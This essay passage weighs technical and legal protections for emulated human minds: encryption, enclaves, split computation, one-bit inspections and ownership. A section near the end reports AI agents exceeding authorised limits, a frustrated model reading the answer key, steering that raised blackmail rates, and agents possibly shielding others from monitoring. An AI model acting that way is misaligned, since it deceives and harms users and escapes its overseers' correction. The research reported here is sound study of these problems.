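Christiano's quantum variant is meant to work without any trusted party. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a small quantum computer could hold a secret with only one copy. Before the controller accepts a new input, it makes the quantum computer change the secret irreversibly and prove it has done so. If the host then restores an old Ruth, the secret she expects no longer exists. Christiano gives the scheme "at least 85% odds" of working, but says it needs new ideas and expert analysis. It would fail against a quantum computer large enough to run the entire home in superposition, and it would not protect copies the host made before Ruth set up the secret.

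This variant draws on the work of Urmila Mahadev, whose protocol lets an ordinary computer check the output of a quantum one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in April 2024 that a full quantum break of the mathematical problem known as learning with errors would break both Mahadev's protocol and homomorphic encryption. The result he was discussing was not presented as a full break. But Ruth would depend on problems like this one staying hard for as long as anyone kept a copy of her. An enclave can erase its key when she moves out, but an obfuscated controller always contains its key, so a host could store the file for decades in case someone solves the underlying problems.

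### A cheaper mixture

Christiano estimates that obfuscation slows computation by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. His faster design runs most of the computation under homomorphic encryption and obfuscates only a small controller that checks and decrypts the results.

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, give a toy example of homomorphic encryption, which they simplify from a scheme by the cryptographer Craig Gentry. The secret key is a prime number $p$. To encrypt a small number $x$, choose a whole number $q$ and compute

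$$c = x + pq$$

Anyone who knows $p$ can recover $x$ as the remainder when $c$ is divided by $p$. Now add or multiply two encrypted numbers:

$$c_1 + c_2 = (x_1 + x_2) + p(q_1 + q_2)$$

$$c_1 c_2 = x_1 x_2 + p(x_1 q_2 + x_2 q_1 + p q_1 q_2)$$

The remainders are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$, as long as these stay small compared with $p$. The host has therefore added or multiplied the hidden numbers without learning them. Additions, subtractions and multiplications are enough to build any circuit, so in principle the host could run a whole brain this way. Secure schemes are more complicated, because each operation uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further computation, and the host must regularly restore it with a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping.

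This kind of encryption hides Ruth's mind but does not prevent tampering. In the toy scheme, multiplying $c$ by ten multiplies the hidden number by ten. A host that knew where the emulator stored pain signals could make them all ten times stronger without reading any of them. The controller must therefore require a proof that the host ran the right program before it signs the new state. Christiano guesses that producing such proofs might take closer to 2 times the original computation than 100 times. The proofs would also have to remain sound against a host that can rewind the machinery that makes them.

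The controller has to be tiny. Suppose the homomorphic part runs $h$ times slower than the unprotected emulation, and the controller does a fraction $f$ as much computing as that emulation would. Then

$$\text{total slowdown} \approx h + 10^{10} f$$

If $h$ is 1,000, the controller takes as much computation as everything else once $f$ reaches one part in ten million. It can check short proofs and decrypt messages, but it can't do any noticeable share of Ruth's thinking.

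The table converts Christiano's guesses into waiting times. It assumes an emulation that would run at human speed on the same hardware without protection.

| Christiano's case | Slowdown | Time to live one subjective day |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscating the whole person and home | 10,000,000,000 | about 27 million years |
| Mixed scheme, if progress is poor | 10,000 | about 27 years |
| Homomorphic encryption, long-run guess | 100 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 days |
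| Mixed scheme, if progress is good | 10 | 10 days |
| Mixed scheme, best case | 2 | 2 days |

At a slowdown of 1,000, Ruth would live at the pace of Hanson's retired emulation while paying for a full-speed machine. If hardware were fast enough to run unprotected emulations at a thousand times human speed, she could live at human speed, but each day would still cost her a thousand times what it cost an unprotected emulation, which few could afford on the wages Hanson predicts.

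Christiano says he would not be at all surprised by a final factor of two, and also that 10 or 10,000 is quite plausible. He is optimistic because almost all the work is brain simulation, and Ruth doesn't mind if the host knows that it is simulating a brain, so the cryptography has to hide only the brain's state. He wrote before anyone had run a large language model under homomorphic encryption at a tolerable speed, and researchers can now compare his guesses with measurements.

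### Neural networks under encryption

Researchers have run Meta's Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on encrypted text. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, took 366.4 seconds to process 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, took 94.5 seconds for the same number of tokens on the same kind of chip. Generating text is slower than processing input, because the model produces one token at a time. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per generated token for the same model.

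A rough calculation turns these times into slowdowns. An unencrypted pass has to read all the model's parameters, which fill about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so the pass takes at least five thousandths of a second. If it takes a hundredth of a second in practice, You and colleagues' version is about 10,000 times slower than normal and Fan and colleagues' about 37,000 times. The lower figure matches both the upper limit that Chrapek and colleagues gave in 2025 and the worst of Christiano's outcomes for the mixed scheme. At that speed, each subjective day would take 27 years. By comparison, *EnclaveX* found that a confidential virtual machine delayed the first token from a similar model by 11 to 38 per cent.

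Encryption would probably slow Ruth down more than it slows the language models. Both teams encrypt the user's text but leave the model's parameters unencrypted, which is reasonable when the parameters are public. In an emulation, the strengths of the connections between neurons would contain much of Ruth's memory and character, so she would have to encrypt them as well. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server's operator may try to read the data but will run the computation correctly, so their 366 seconds do not include time to prove that the server did so.

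Accuracy is a further problem. CKKS, the encryption scheme both teams use, does approximate arithmetic and can only add and multiply directly. Other functions, such as exponentials and square roots, have to be approximated by polynomials that are accurate only over a limited range. Fan and colleagues choose the ranges from sample text and add safety margins in case later inputs fall outside them. Small errors may not matter in a model that processes one passage and stops, but Ruth's emulator would compute each state from the previous one for years, so its designers would have to show that these errors did not build up into a change in her.

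The trend is more encouraging. You et al. ran BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model, in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU. They used an encrypted design called THOR, which had an originally reported time of 602 seconds. Most of that gain came from better software. Another gain of the same size would cut the slowdown for Llama from a factor of 10,000 to about 400, within the range Christiano expects in the long run. Renting more chips helps less. You et al. processed the Llama input less than four times as fast with eight H100s as with one.

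### Splitting a mind among several hosts

Ruth could also divide herself between hosts so that none of them held anything readable. In the simplest version, called secret sharing, she hides a number $x$ by choosing a random number $r$, giving $r$ to one host and $x - r$ to another. Each share looks random by itself. The hosts can add hidden numbers by adding their own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Cryptographers call the general method secure multi-party computation.

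The calculations alone are slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested small neural networks on a laptop and found that the cryptographic computation took 50 to 200 times as long as normal, excluding network traffic. At that rate, each subjective day for Ruth would take 50 to 200 days, plus the time the hosts need to exchange data. For larger models, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier systems that took five to eight minutes to produce one token from a seven-billion-parameter model. It also cites a system that sent about 285 gigabytes between the parties.

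Distance between the hosts would slow a mind further. *FuseFSS* (2026), which splits language models between two servers, assumes a four-millisecond delay between them over a wide-area network. If Ruth's emulator advanced in one-millisecond steps and the hosts exchanged one message per step, that delay would limit her to at most a quarter of human speed, however fast their computers were. Putting the hosts in the same building would shorten the delay, but a single burglar or court order might then reach both.

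Splitting the mind does have one advantage over obfuscation. When every host's share is needed, any one honest host can keep the others from rewinding Ruth by refusing to go back to its old share. But if the hosts secretly combine their shares, they can read her. Ruth would have to judge whether companies in different countries, with different owners, were really independent, which cannot be proved mathematically. Any one host could also stop her by switching off its machine.

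### Whether an encrypted mind would be conscious

An encrypted emulation of Ruth would give the same answers as an unencrypted one, apart from small errors. It is less clear whether it would have the same experiences, or any, so Ruth might lose her inner life by using encryption to protect it.

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson describes a thought experiment he credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Someone simulates your brain under homomorphic encryption and hides the only decryption key in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Aaronson asks whether it is silently producing your consciousness.

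Aaronson does not claim to know, and he presented the talk as entertainment. But he explores a condition that would settle several such puzzles at once, which is that a conscious system must constantly amplify microscopic events into irreversible records. On this view an encrypted brain "might no longer work", because nobody could assume that the microscopic events were encrypted too, and they would leak information. Aaronson also suggests that a conscious system would have no clean digital description that an outsider could copy and use to predict its behaviour. An emulation on a conventional computer has such a description, since it is a file. If Aaronson's condition is right, Ruth is not conscious on any ordinary machine, whether or not she is encrypted.

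Jessica Taylor (2025), in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that an encrypted mind probably would be conscious. She first distinguishes the physical state of the universe, the mental states of the minds in it, and whatever reality underlies both. Readers who think mental states do not exist will reject this distinction. She then assumes that the physical state fixes the mental states, so two physically identical worlds cannot differ in what anyone believes or feels. Anyone who believes in a soul that acts independently of physics will disagree.

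Next she assumes that a digital computer could be conscious. One of her reasons is a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which engineers gradually replace a brain with a simulation that behaves identically. If the simulation had no experiences, the person's experiences would have to fade or suddenly vanish while the person went on talking as though nothing had changed. Someone can reject this argument by holding that only organic matter can be conscious, or that brains do something no computer can simulate. Taylor also assumes that homomorphic encryption can resist any computer that physics allows, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

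The most important step for Ruth concerns a key that lies right beside the computer. Taylor argues that the encryption then hides nothing in practice and is just another layer of software, like a virtual machine. She imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers so that it can decrypt their finished work without anyone having experienced doing it. The work might include papers about consciousness, and she finds it dubious that nobody was conscious while writing them. Anyone who rejects this step has to accept that an ordinary program can be conscious but deny that an encrypted version of it can be.

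Taylor then moves the key away one centimetre at a time, until it is a light year from the computer. If distance mattered, either some particular centimetre would end the experience, or the experience would gradually weaken while the mind behaved exactly as before. Finally, someone destroys the key. Anyone who thinks this ends the experience must accept that an event a light year away can change a person's consciousness without physically affecting them.

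Her last two steps imply that, with the key gone, no feasible computation could work out from the physical state what the encrypted mind believed, although the mind itself would know. In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson retells an example of this from Daniel Gottesman, a quantum computing theorist. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key that encrypted them, but not the decryption key. She uploads her brain, encrypts the emulation with the same public key, and has it read the emails. If the encrypted Alice is conscious, she sees them in plain text, but getting their contents back out would take as long as breaking the encryption.

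Taylor thinks cases like this leave three possibilities. Minds may contain facts that nobody could feasibly derive even from a complete account of reality, reality may have more computing power than physics does, or reality may hold more information than physics does. She finds the first the least intuitive and does not know how to choose between the other two. One commenter replied that the physical state of the air and light fixes how a rainbow looks, even if nobody can efficiently calculate its appearance, so the difficulty of calculating something is not evidence that anything exists beyond physics. The reply seems right, but it does not undermine Taylor's case for encrypted consciousness, which the commenter accepted.

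Ruth doesn't need all of it. In Christiano's mixed design, the controller contains the decryption key and uses it whenever she communicates. The host cannot extract the key, but the key is still inside the host's machine, so her situation is much closer to having the key beside the computer than to having it in another galaxy.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Gottesman's example, argued that Alice would experience nothing. On her theory, the universe runs a program only if a different output from the program would have meant a different physical history, judged by what the person in question knows about the world. Alice cannot predict how her choices relate to the computer's encrypted states, which look random to her, so judged by what she knows, nothing is running her. Kosoy offered this as an informal sketch and allowed a possible exception for an Alice who knows the key.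 Ruth might pass the test without the key because she sends readable letters to her friends. A different thought would produce a different letter, and she can predict the difference.

Wegloop and Vach, who posted their argument in 2020, use the same kind of encryption to reach the opposite conclusion from Taylor. In their toy scheme, with the keys 3 and 5, the number 10 decrypts to 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, and 6 does the reverse. With both keys, 15 decrypts to 0 and 16 decrypts to 1. These four numbers are enough to write any two messages of equal length as a single string. The ambiguity survives computation because the computer performs the same additions and multiplications whichever key someone later uses. One run of an emulator could therefore simulate a person being asked their name under one key and the same person watching a cat play with yarn under the other.

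Wegloop and Vach then test the assumption that a simulation which behaves exactly like a person also has that person's experiences. If experience depends only on the computation, the single run would have to feel both like being asked one's name and like watching the cat, which are different experiences. If it depends on where the encrypted input came from, nobody could say which experience would result if the same string came from a random number generator. They therefore conclude that simulating a person will not in general reproduce what the person feels, though the simulation might feel something else.

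The contradiction disappears if the run contains two experiences instead of one, odd as that would be. Wegloop and Vach consider this reply and reject it because, on a loose enough interpretation, even a shaken box of sand briefly computes a human mind and many others. But the encrypted run has a much better claim than the sand. Each number in it leaves one remainder when divided by 3 and another when divided by 5. The two sets of remainders develop independently, and both follow the emulator's rules at every step and for any input. The sand matches a mind only by luck, after someone has searched for the right grains. Practical schemes such as CKKS already pack many separate values into one encrypted number and compute on all of them at once, so a host could run several emulations together in the same stream of data.

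If Wegloop and Vach are right despite this, Ruth cannot escape their conclusion by choosing an enclave, since it covers every simulation of a person, encrypted or not. An enclave does avoid the puzzle about encryption itself. It decrypts data inside the chip before computing on it, so the processor that runs Ruth works with the same readable numbers as an unprotected one. Someone who accepts that an ordinary emulation could be conscious, but is unsure about an encrypted one, therefore has a reason to choose the enclave even if cryptography becomes just as fast.

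## The case for keeping computers open to inspection

Suppose a thief finds an unencrypted backup of Ruth, made before she had an enclave. The thief rents an enclave in the data centre where she now lives, loads the stolen copy, and spends a month trying to force passwords out of it. The chip hides the thief's enclave from the company that owns the building, just as it hides Ruth's, so even an honest company could not see the crime. Police who seized the machine would learn little, because cutting the power wipes the enclave's working memory.

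An enclave protects whoever chooses the program that runs in it, and that may be someone who is imprisoning a digital person. Advocates of inspection therefore want any computer that could hold a mind to stay open to outside checks. They have even more reason to dislike obfuscation, since an obfuscated program that imprisons a digital person could run on any machine, with no chip to attest to what is running.

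Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make the case most directly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They warn that someone could create, imprison, copy or murder digital minds "all within a computer" without anyone outside noticing. They conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house such minds, including privately owned computers, and they suggest an equivalent of child protection services. The comparison fits because an abused child often cannot call for help and the privacy of the home hides the abuser. Bostrom and Shulman offered these propositions tentatively and thought it too early to call for government regulation.

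They also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. On this view, hidden abuse looks worse because a single rack of computers could contain a great deal of suffering. A victim running at a thousand times human speed would live through about 19 years between weekly inspections.

### Mind crime

Bostrom and Shulman also consider what they call mind crime, in which a capable enough AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and mistreat them there, without needing a second computer. In their example, a contented digital actor may play a grieving character, as a human actor may. But a digital "method actor" might model the character in so much detail that the character really grieved while the actor felt fine.

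Bostrom and Shulman write that, to protect such victims, regulators may need to monitor and restrict harms that happen entirely within an AI's private thoughts. This would be more intrusive than any search of a human's home. As far as anybody knows, people can imagine cruelty without hurting anyone, because the characters they imagine have no experiences. A regulator would have to decide how detailed an AI's imagined character can become before it does have experiences, and no agreed theory of consciousness can settle that.

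Ruth should be no better at creating minds in her imagination than the human whose brain she copies. But her home might have terabytes of spare memory, which she could use to run a second person. An inspector could look for this by checking the other programs in her home, without reading her thoughts. That separation might not exist in an AI with a different design, since its model of another person could be mixed up with the rest of its thinking.

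### What an inspector can learn from attestation

An attestation is useful to an inspector only if the inspector, or somebody they trust, has read the program it identifies.

Ruth's emulator and home program are public. An inspector who recognises their fingerprints knows that the resident can refuse messages and pause herself. The home program could also send a signed message every day for as long as the resident agreed, and a missing message would prompt an inspection. If the thief had to use this home program, the stolen copy could stop the interrogation. Public code can therefore rule out many kinds of abuse without anyone looking at Ruth.

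But the fingerprint covers the program, not the data it works on. The thief might edit the stolen mind before loading it, so that it cooperated and reported that all was well. Ruth might also use her own home to hold a victim. The home program could prevent this by refusing to run anything not on a public list, though Ruth would then need permission to run software she wrote herself.

When the program is secret, an inspector learns much less. The signature shows that the chip is genuine, and perhaps that the program has not changed since last week, but the inspector would see only a meaningless string of characters whether the program modeled proteins or tortured digital people. Memory and electricity use might show that an enclave is too small to hold a mind. A government that agreed with Bostrom and Shulman would have to require large enclaves to run only programs that inspectors had read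 or that let an approved inspector in.

A criminal can also keep a machine off every register and never ask it for an attestation. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) gives a similar warning about arms control, where it is especially hard to prove that a country has none of a banned material. Banning enclaves would not solve this problem, because an ordinary computer in a locked cellar can hide a victim too. But if the police got into the cellar, they might be able to find the victim by reading an ordinary computer's memory while it was running, which they could not do with an enclave. This is a good argument against large enclaves with secret programs, but a much weaker one against Ruth's enclave.

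### Inspectors who forget

Bostrom and Shulman think inspection can be compatible with privacy, and propose using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a private computer and report whether it had found criminal activity. It would then discard its memories of the visit, which amounts to being rewound with its consent. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

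Hanson expects emulations to use the same method. In his scenario, most work is done by "spurs", copies that an emulation makes for a short task and then ends or retires. A police spur could study someone's private information and report only violations of the law.

He also describes a "safe" that releases a single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose Ruth wants to convince a sceptical official that she has good reason to refuse an order, but cannot reveal the reason. She and the official each put a copy of themselves into the safe. Ruth's copy explains everything, and the official's copy answers whether it now agrees. Both copies then end, and the original official learns whether they would agree with Ruth if they knew what she knows. Because the safe has to be sealed against everyone outside, one copy could mistreat the other unseen.

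An inspector with a mind would also be a digital person who might need protection. Some inspectors would see terrible things and then lose the memory of them. They might agree to this, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent does not reliably protect a digital mind, particularly when somebody has engineered it or when one unusually compliant individual copies itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". A police force made of copies of one obliging inspector could easily become such an underclass. An ordinary program with no interests of its own would be a better inspector if it could do the job.

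Garfinkel suggests how such a program might work. He compares it to a bomb-sniffing dog, which ideally reveals only whether a bag contains explosives, whereas a police officer who searches the bag by hand has to see everything in it. In his design for a whole society, companies keep their users' data, a government agency writes a program to recognise a particular crime, and an independent body checks that the program rarely flags innocent people. The agency and the companies then run it together using secure multi-party computation. The agency receives only a list of suspects and needs a judge's approval to see more.

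Garfinkel describes a system for finding value-added tax fraud in Estonia that compared companies' declared sales and purchases without revealing their accounts. It worked as a proof of concept, but Estonia did not adopt it. *Confidential Auditing*, an earlier proposal, combines the same kind of private computation with secure timestamps, so that nobody can alter a record after committing to it. Ruth's home program could timestamp a hash of her state every hour, which would make it harder for a host to remove evidence of abuse before an inspection.

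The slowness of such cryptography is less of a problem for inspecting a mind than for running one, because an inspector can check samples. If checking a mind takes about as much computing as running it, and the cryptography slows computing by a factor of 1,000, an inspector could examine one second of Ruth's activity in about 17 minutes. Ruth would not have to slow down during the inspection.

### An inspection that reveals one bit

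An enclave could perform the same inspection at close to normal speed. The government publishes an inspector program, and Ruth's friends read it, rebuild it and record its fingerprint $m_I$. For the inspection, the program starts in its own enclave. Ruth's home program checks its attestation against $m_I$ and sends it an encrypted copy of her recent states and inputs. The inspector program also checks the home program's fingerprint, since a modified home program could send forged data in which Ruth seems happy.

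The inspector program examines the data and sets $b$ to 1 for "abuse found" or 0 for "none found". The chip signs the result together with the inspector's fingerprint, the enclave's identity $e$ and the date $d$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m_I,\; e,\; d,\; b)$$

The inspector program then erases its working memory. The government receives only the signed message.

If the enclave's own program is secret, the inspector program must start first and then load the secret program under its supervision, as an operating system loads an application. This order is necessary because nobody can trust an unknown program to hand over the right data. The secret program's owner would not have to show it to any human.

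A sequence of $n$ yes-or-no answers has only $2^n$ possible forms. If $S$ is everything about Ruth that the inspector program sees, and $B_1, \dots, B_n$ are its answers, then the information that the answers give about her cannot exceed

$$I(S;\; B_1, \dots, B_n) \le n \text{ bits}$$

In practice, an inspection's answer would usually reveal much less, because an answer that everyone expects carries little information. If each inspection had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in "abuse found", a year of daily inspections would reveal about four bits on average. The reports would also have to arrive on a fixed schedule, because a program that could choose among 1,024 moments to send its answer could convey another ten bits through the timing.

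The limit restricts how much the government learns, but not what it learns. A dishonest inspector program could reveal Ruth's 128-bit password in 128 days by reporting one bit each day. A single bit could also reveal whether she belongs to a banned political party. The limit is therefore useful only if Ruth's friends can tell from the code what the program reports, and would notice if anyone replaced it.

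*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar hardware to help rival states check one another's AI development. A "guarantee processor" would sit in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip and monitor all data going in or out. It could certify that training a model had used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure. The design would be open source so that states that distrust one another could all examine it.

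The proposal was not written for digital persons, and parts of it would be dangerous for them. In one version, a guarantee processor that misses a regular update, perhaps due every three months, stops its chip from working. If Ruth were running on that chip, she would be unconscious until somebody installed the update. Petrie and colleagues also say that their hardware could govern only the most powerful AI systems. If a single emulation could run on less powerful hardware, a kidnapper might never need a chip with a guarantee processor.

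### Who writes the inspector

Publishing the inspector program helps only if its readers can find a carefully hidden flaw. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. The parties could build the bot together, but this fails if one cannot detect a trap hidden by the other. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled party could inspect it. Similarly, Ruth's friends might write the inspector program, if they were capable of it, and let the government's experts check it.

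The government might want to keep the program secret so that abusers could not study it. Garfinkel suggests that a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could convince the public that an agency was running only an approved program. Ruth would then have to trust whoever approved it, so the choice of inspectors would matter more.

Even an inspector program that nobody has rigged will make mistakes, and Garfinkel points out that accuracy is hardest to achieve for rare crimes. Suppose one enclave in 100,000 hides a victim and the program is right 99.9 per cent of the time. In a million enclaves it would find nearly all ten victims, but it would also flag about 1,000 innocent residents, so around 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. If every alarm led to a full search, those 1,000 people would lose their privacy completely. A second, independently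 written program could recheck each case before any person looked, though it would help little if it made the same mistakes.

The inspector program could also serve bad laws. Garfinkel notes that surveillance that protects privacy helps to enforce unjust laws as well as it does just ones. The searches might also multiply, because Bostrom and Shulman observe that when most citizens live inside computers, laws on minimum wages, gambling, prostitution and drugs may have to apply there too. A government that had already installed a program to find torture victims would only have to update it to search for gamblers as well.

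### Whether a program can recognise suffering

Most of the proposal depends on being able to tell a suffering mind from a contented one. An emulation is probably the easiest case. If neuroscientists know which patterns of brain activity accompany severe pain in humans, an inspector program can look for the same patterns in a faithful copy. The program could also compare what the resident says with what happened to them. It would still have trouble telling abuse from grief, or from a painful memory the resident chose to revisit.

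Other artificial minds are much harder to judge. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a virtual animal whose damage sensors produce a negative training signal. It could learn to protect an injured limb and seek out a virtual painkiller, and so meet the behavioural tests scientists use for pain in animals. The same learning algorithm could run in a program that handled only numbers, with no limb to protect. If the animal suffers, that program may too, but an inspector looking for familiar signs of pain would miss it. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that anyone can yet locate the zero point between good and bad experience in a current AI system.

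*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies a related property of language models. It uses "functional welfare" to mean dispositions and behaviour that resemble good or bad welfare and vary with the model's own representation of how well it is doing. The paper does not claim that the models feel anything. When the researchers repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, several indicators of frustration rose and the model became more likely to break the rules. The rate at which it read the answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The researchers call these results preliminary.

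They also cite other researchers' finding that 25 models have a "pain direction", a pattern of internal activity that responds to harm aimed at the model. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, models that had chosen to harm the user in at most 4 per cent of trials did so in 25 to 75 per cent. When conversation alone activated the pattern, no model chose the harmful option. The pattern therefore has some connection with behaviour, but the strongest evidence for this connection comes from artificial conditions.

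Jhaveri et al. propose three tests to apply before attributing such a state to a model. Several measures of the state should agree, and the state should predict behaviour in situations other than the one that produced it. A model trained to be in a better or worse state should also still differ from the original after both have read the same conversation. These are sensible standards for an inspector program too, but passing them would show only that a state works like distress. Gemma's frustration disappears after a little further training, and an inspector would need to know whether such training had ended a bad state or only removed the signs of one.

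The present evidence could justify using an inspector program's output as a reason to investigate further, but not as sufficient grounds to imprison a host or clear a host of suspicion when that output is a single bit.

### Monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviour

Advocates of inspection also worry about what a digital mind might do to others. Developers monitor their AI systems to catch dangerous behaviour, and the case for monitoring grew stronger in 2026 after incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authorised limits. Bostrom and Shulman expect that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of the people around them, may need close surveillance during some periods. An enclave that kept developers out would protect such a system's privacy but also hide its plans.

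The monitoring might wrong the AI system if it has interests. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examined this conflict in a 2025 paper, *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* According to MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, they argue that most standard safety methods would raise ethical concerns if developers used them on a being that mattered morally. Confining an AI system resembles captivity, and deceiving it about its situation resembles propaganda. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, raises privacy concerns, and for a digital person it would be a form of mind-reading.

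Others think the conflict is real but limited. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that restricting an AI system's behaviour could harm it, but calls the tension with safety "partial". A comment in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, an online discussion, reports Shulman's argument that a takeover by AI systems could be even worse for AI welfare. If he is right, some monitoring would protect digital minds as well as humans. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, one view was that safety and welfare were likely to conflict. Another was that people would make sacrifices to protect AI systems only if humans benefited too, so safety measures that served both were the best way to improve AI welfare.

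Jhaveri and colleagues respond to Long, Sebo and Sims by arguing that developers should monitor welfare-like states for the sake of safety. They cite an experiment in which artificially strengthening a pattern linked to desperation raised a model's rate of blackmail in a test from 22 to 72 per cent. If distress makes an AI system more dangerous, its developers have a selfish reason to notice and relieve it. Monitoring would then serve both safety and welfare, but the conflict over privacy would remain, because developers would see more of the system's inner life than before.

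*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports a substantial trade-off between training models in ways that would help them flourish, if they had welfare, and training them to be less dangerous to humanity. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI agent that cared about other agents' welfare might want to shield them from monitoring. Researchers have not established that concern for welfare has this effect in current models.

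A one-bit report would rarely give a developer enough information to find out what went wrong and correct it. The case for putting today's AI systems in sealed enclaves that exclude their developers is weak, because the systems' interest in privacy is uncertain and developers clearly need to understand their failures. The balance would be different for Ruth, whose interests are much clearer and whose abilities are roughly human.

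Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to treat an AI system fairly even if its developers cannot yet safely give it privacy. They think misaligned systems may be owed compensation for being restricted to protect the public. Developers could save copies of the systems' states and compensate the systems after the most dangerous period was over. Until then, the saved copies would need protection from thieves.

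## The case for ownership and law over technical protection

The simplest way for Ruth to be safe from a host is to run without one, which is Christiano's "plan A". However, he expects many digital people to run on someone else's infrastructure because they want to live close together. He guesses that even there they will mostly handle the danger "by trust rather than by wacky cryptographic schemes".

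People who favour ownership and law want legal rights to back that trust. A patient under anaesthetic cannot resist the surgeon and has no physical protection. The patient is still reasonably safe, because a surgeon who harmed a patient on purpose would lose their career and probably go to prison. On this view, Ruth needs a legal claim to her own body, and a court that will enforce it, more than she needs a better chip.

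### Owning the machine

The philosopher Anders Sandberg proposed in 2014 that emulated people should have legal protection or own the hardware they run on, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies". Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes this proposal and doubts it would be enough.

If Ruth owned a computer in a locked room of her own, nobody else could lawfully open it, copy her or switch her off. She would also control the electricity supply, which an enclave leaves under the host's control. But unless she also bought a robot, she would need someone else to replace failed parts, and that person could harm her. If she put her computer in a commercial data centre, other people could still physically reach it, and her ownership would only give her a legal claim against them. To stop a lender from repossessing the computer if she fell behind on her payments, the law would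 have to treat it as her body rather than as collateral.

How much Ruth gives up under plan A depends on how fast she runs. Light can travel 15,000 kilometres and back in a tenth of a second, so at human speed she could keep her machine on another continent and talk comfortably with her friends, network delays aside. Hanson's 15-kilometre limit applies only to people who run a thousand times faster, so they would be the most likely to rent.

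All of this assumes that the law lets Ruth own things. If the law treats her as data, her computer, her savings and her own file belong to somebody else, and police who came to settle a dispute would hand her back to the host.

### Chomanski's competing protectors

Chomanski, a philosopher, argues that the vulnerability of emulations is mainly a problem of institutional design. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and that person is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats each condition as a matter of degree, so Ruth becomes less vulnerable if she needs less from any host, if ten independent hosts would take her instead of one, or if rules limit what hosts may refuse her.

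Chomanski's main argument is a thought experiment. A genie offers Balthasar the chance to bring a frozen embryo to life. The child will probably have a decent life, but will carry a hidden device that lets Balthasar change their moods, intelligence and personality, or kill them. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, because he will never misuse the device, but not in a world of sadists, where institutions would not help because sadists would run them too. Real people fall between these extremes, so whether it is right to create an emulation depends largely on how those with power over it are likely to behave.

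Chomanski criticises the obvious remedies on the grounds that officials are real people too. Interest groups could capture an agency that licensed the makers of emulations. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, which counts against Bostrom and Shulman's idea of an equivalent service for digital minds. He finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. Democratic oversight might restrain officials, but he doubts that voters would bother to find out how emulations were being treated.

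He makes the same objection to Sandberg's proposal, since ordinary, self-interested people would have to introduce and enforce both the laws and the technical protections. The objection is stronger against the laws, because an enclave does not depend on an official's goodwill every day once it is running, although somebody still has to make it honestly and get hosts to use it.

For humanlike emulations, Chomanski proposes competing protection agencies. Ruth would pay one out of her wages and could move to another if it served her badly. Agencies would look for mistreated emulations because each would be a potential customer. He suggests agencies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. If emulation preserves personal identity, Ruth could have signed a contract with an agency before her brain was scanned. Alternatively, emulations could choose their citizenship, and states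 would compete to protect them in return for taxes.

An emulated cat or dog could not hire an agency or apply for citizenship. Chomanski would therefore let other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages, which would make finding an abused animal profitable. He admits that this would give people who might sue a financial interest in abuse, and suggests that companies selling liability insurance to the makers of emulations might help limit it.

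The scheme for humanlike emulations works less well for those who most need protection. Ruth can change agencies only if she has money, can get a message out and can take her mind with her, and a hostile host could prevent all three. The host could also send her agency forged letters saying that she was happy. A stolen copy of Ruth, much like the emulated cat, has no income and cannot contact anyone outside. The right of strangers to sue would therefore help the copy more than the right to choose a protector.

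Chomanski also compares the records of existing institutions with only a sketch of the ones he proposes, as he partly acknowledges. He does not know how to prevent a race to the bottom in which jurisdictions narrow their definition of abuse to attract research. That race could be very fast, because a host might need only minutes to send a file to a country with weaker laws.

### Law without security

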